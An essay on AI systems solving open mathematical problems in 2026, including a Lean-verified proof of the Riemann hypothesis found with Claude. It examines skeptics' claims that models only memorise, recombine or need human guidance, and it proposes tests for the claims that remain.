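When models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a skeptic could reply that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers and are weak evidence of research ability. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this objection. It was a good objection because it suggested the next test, which was whether models could solve open problems. These have no published solutions, so a model that solves one can't be reciting it. Models solved a great many of them during 2026.

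### Three results, and who did what

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to list. The function encodes the positions of the prime numbers. If the conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x is wrong by only about √x. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independently written checkers had accepted the proof and two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement.

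The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each point, there are at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and picked the setting where they might carry over. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" after that, in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann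 Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean by the next day.

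OpenAI published that proof together with a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The new algorithm's time grows more slowly. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. It is harder to tell what people contributed at OpenAI, which names only itself as the author of its October results, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out.

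### Could a model have looked these up?

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong. A model that only reproduced stored text could therefore have recited many such proofs, but Lean would have rejected them.

The label "open" is less reliable for obscure problems. On the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, but nobody had noticed. If a model "solves" such a problem, the old solution may have been in its training data.

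A famous open problem can also be closer to a solution than it seems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress he made with Alpöge hours earlier, building on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. There was no finished proof to copy, but part of the approach had already been published.

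The First Proof contest tries to avoid both difficulties. Working mathematicians contribute problems so new that they "cannot be found" in any model's training data, according to Andrew Sutherland of MIT in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers in the second round, in June 2026. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

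Companies may also publicize only the problems that suit their models. A list made beforehand, like the one in the AlphaEvolve study, guards against this, although METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls solved problems on such lists a crude measure of progress. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted, the Riemann hypothesis was also the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before one was announced, they still expected it in 2035.

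So the claim that models only reproduce stored answers is false. Several narrower claims remain.

| Condition | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| "Only counterexamples" | A proof that something holds in every case |
| "Only with human guidance" | A solution found without mathematical help from a person |
| "Only recombination of known techniques" | A proof that needs a technique nobody had used before |
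| "No new concepts or theories" | A concept from a model that mathematicians adopt |
| "Only where answers can be checked automatically" | Equal success on tasks that only experts or slow experiments can judge |

Most of these were predictable. In August 2026, the day after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, Borretti's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* listed the objections he expected and how he thought events would refute each. Conditions that were easy to predict can still be worth testing.

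### "Only counterexamples"

This was a fair summary of the first big successes. OpenAI's unit distance result in May was a disproof, and Alpöge then used a language model to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a map made of polynomials is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes his three-dimensional counterexample, which fits in one social media post. Its determinant is always −2, but it sends several points to the same place. A computer can try many candidates and check each one quickly, so there was reason to expect machines to do best at finding counterexamples.

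The autumn results refuted the condition. The Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture both cover infinitely many cases. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

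Someone could still claim that models are better at finding counterexamples than at proving things. The shares are evidence against this but can't refute it, because they are shares of the problems solved, not of the problems attempted. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. If 400 of them were false conjectures, it would have found counterexamples to almost 20% of those and solved only 8% of the rest. Nobody knows how many are false, since most of the 4,000 are still open. The claim can't be tested until people or machines settle more of them.

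### "Only with human guidance"

Gary Marcus offered this condition two days after the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced the proof alone. He is probably right about this proof. Quanta Magazine also reports that the result seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, "unlike other recent AI-powered results".

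The exception in that remark refutes the general condition. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, though the company used a different procedure for the most famous one, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a mathematician can now get results by giving a model a link to an open problem and some words of encouragement, without subtle coaching.

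In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it produced a lesser result about the zeta function as a byproduct. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the record of one copy of Claude that worked on it for three and a half hours. Another copy of Claude had given it instructions, but the approach they suggested led nowhere, and it reached its result by a route they hadn't mentioned. Afterwards, two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, and another employee helped Claude translate it into Lean.

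Companies choose which records to publish, and only ten of OpenAI's 372 results came with their prompts. First Proof is also better evidence here, because in its second round the organizers ran the systems themselves and contestants had little chance to help them.

Skeptics can still claim that models need an expert's guidance on the hardest problems. This claim would be false if a model settled P versus NP, which is still open, given only the problem statement. Even if the claim is true, it concerns independence rather than memorization, since a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the problem and the method has not memorized the proof.

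### "Only recombination of known techniques"

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a good case for this condition because human experts have unpacked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof shows that the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that allows an error of about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis, but no bound of this kind was known before. Leech and colleagues are unsure how original the proof is. It contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

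Even if a skeptic calls that recombination, number theorists had failed to find it. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought the result was "complete science fiction".

Another of them, Roman Sauer, gives a good reason to think the condition would also exclude a lot of human mathematics. He repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. His own is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says could not be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". People get credit for reusing known techniques in this way. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced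 twenty years earlier, and added powerful tools of his own.

Whether a proof only recombines known steps depends on how finely one divides it. Every proof in Lean applies fixed logical rules step by step, so at that level even Euclid's proofs are recombination, and no proof could count against the claim that models only recombine. If only a whole new field counts as new, almost all mathematicians have only recombined too. The useful level is in between, where specialists talk about "a technique". Someone could test the claim by rewriting recent proofs by people and by models in a uniform style and asking specialists which ones contain a technique that is new to them. If recombination separates models from people, the specialists should find new techniques mainly in the human proofs.

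Nobody can run this test on the Riemann proof yet. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques or concepts. The day before, the Lean and Mathlib communities had written that they looked forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". Neither statement is strong evidence, because nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole proof. He drafted a prose version with Claude but didn't publish it because it was more than 250,000 pages long. One expert told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean version gave anyone a reason to take Alpöge's summary seriously.

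### "No new concepts or theories"

Some people held this view before the autumn, so for them it isn't an excuse. In April, Bessis (2026) argued in *The fall of the theorem economy* that AI could take over theorem proving and barely affect mathematics, because the product of mathematics is understanding. He says one of his best results is a theorem that is "shockingly easy" to prove once the preliminaries are right. In such cases, most of the achievement is finding the right definitions, which a contest that supplies the statements to prove doesn't test.

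The condition rules out a definite outcome, but testing it takes years, because a concept proves its worth when other people use it for problems it was not made for. Supporters could predict now, for example, that no definition a model introduces in 2026 will be in regular use among specialists in 2031. On the other side, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that if mathematicians came to understand the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers, they would do all sorts of new things with them. If they study the papers for years and find nothing to reuse, he will have been wrong.

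Leech and colleagues note that other work has already built on the quasi-Riemann result. This favors him a little, but people can use a theorem without adopting any concept from its proof.

Few human mathematicians ever introduce a theory that others adopt, so this condition reasonably describes something the best mathematicians do that models haven't been shown to do. It doesn't support the claim that models memorize, because nearly everyone who has ever proved a theorem would also fail it.

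### "Only where answers can be checked automatically"

This condition is the best supported, because developers can train models on huge numbers of machine-checked proofs and programs, but no machine can check a business strategy in the same way. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an amazing feat that didn't generalize to much else.

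Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the idea more testable. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is a legitimate refinement because it explains the successes in mathematics without relying on the need to save an old claim, and it predicts where models will keep falling short.

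The claim is most likely to be wrong in saying that the gap is "growing". To test this, someone could give each new generation of models verifiable and open-ended tasks that take skilled people equally long, and have expert panels grade the open-ended answers without knowing who wrote them. The claim fails if the gap between the two scores shrinks. The experts must agree with one another well enough to detect an improvement. Otherwise, the open-ended scores would stay flat however much the models improved.

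Supporters should also decide which tasks count as verifiable before they see the scores, so that the boundary doesn't move to fit the results. If models became excellent at diagnosing rare diseases, someone could say that diagnoses were verifiable all along, since doctors eventually learn what the patient had. "Verifiable" would then mean "whatever models can do", and the claim would be empty. Some tasks are borderline, such as weather forecasting, where anyone can check the answer but only after waiting.

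The strict claim that models succeed only where a computer can check their work looks too strong even for mathematics. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, and the rest were written arguments for people to read. Within days, the company had to withdraw three results and repair fourteen. That is a modest number for 372 problems, but mathematicians had had little time to look for mistakes.

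Yudkowsky accepts the same boundary but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including, he thinks, making better AI. He and Marcus could settle part of their disagreement by naming testable tasks outside mathematics and predicting how soon models will outdo specialists at them.

### A model that stops at 1911

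Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that bears on several of these conditions. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training data could not contain the answer, and a model that succeeded would have produced a new theory of the physical world, not just proved someone else's statement.

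The theory would have to account for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, and predict how far the Sun bends starlight, so nobody would need to judge the result by taste. Einstein's 1911 prediction for the bending was half the correct value.

A determined skeptic could still call a success recombination. By 1911, physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small distances, and mathematicians, starting with Riemann, had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein's achievement was to see that the physics and the geometry belonged together. Anyone who plans to dismiss a success as recombination should say beforehand that general relativity was recombination too.

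A failure would prove less, partly because almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed. A model could match a good scientist and still not pass. There is also much less text to learn from. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, on about 80 billion tokens of historical text, which ends at 1913 for the earliest version. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so if Ranke-4B can't find general relativity, the most likely reason is its small size.

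Collections of old text can also contain later writing. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, from English text published before 1931. An earlier version contained information about the New Deal, which began in 1933, so its training text must have included later writing. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and one paragraph about Einstein would spoil Hassabis's test.

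Models like these can already answer smaller questions. Given a few example programs in the prompt, talkie could write some very simple ones in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, though most of its attempts failed. In one case it turned a cipher's encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The successes can't be recall of Python code, but they are much simpler achievements than discovering general relativity.

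### Two revised positions

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander exchanged open letters in 2026 about whether AI could greatly exceed human intelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander recalls a debate from 2022, when models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to fix such mistakes. By his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, a forecast that proved wrong. In 2023 Pinker said of the models' abilities, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

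Alexander quotes a more general argument from Pinker's 2026 letter, that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others" and that observation and experiment limit what it can know. The first claim is true of every person and every machine, so no proof could count against it. It could be tested if Pinker named some problems that models will stay bad at. The second claim can already be tested, because it implies that progress should be much slower in sciences that depend on new experiments than in mathematics, which needs none. A model that reliably predicted the results of new biology experiments from published data would show that observation limits AI much less than Pinker supposes.

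Alexander's own claims vary in the same way. He says that each generation of models will be better than the last, which the next release could show to be false. He also says that AI will exceed human intelligence "at some point", which can't be shown to be false because it has no date. His most useful claim is that abilities rise together, so that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training. A generation that improved greatly in mathematics and not at all in anything else would count against him. It would also be an extreme case of Kapoor and colleagues' growing gap, so comparing gains across abilities could produce evidence against either side.

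The philosopher Dan Williams recommends "responsible AI scepticism". He gives up the claims that models are only parrots or fancy autocomplete, that they can't do things they plainly can, and that progress is about to stop. He still thinks that AI self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. He says he knows of no decisive argument for these doubts.

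This is mostly a concession, and an open one, because he says which claims failed and acknowledges that skeptics made them. He still disagrees with people who say that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. Their dates make his position testable, since he is wrong if they are right on time. Without those dates, "slower" would rule out very little. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A skeptic who expects this to slow down could say by how much and by when, for example that the doubling time will be back above seven months by the end of 2028.
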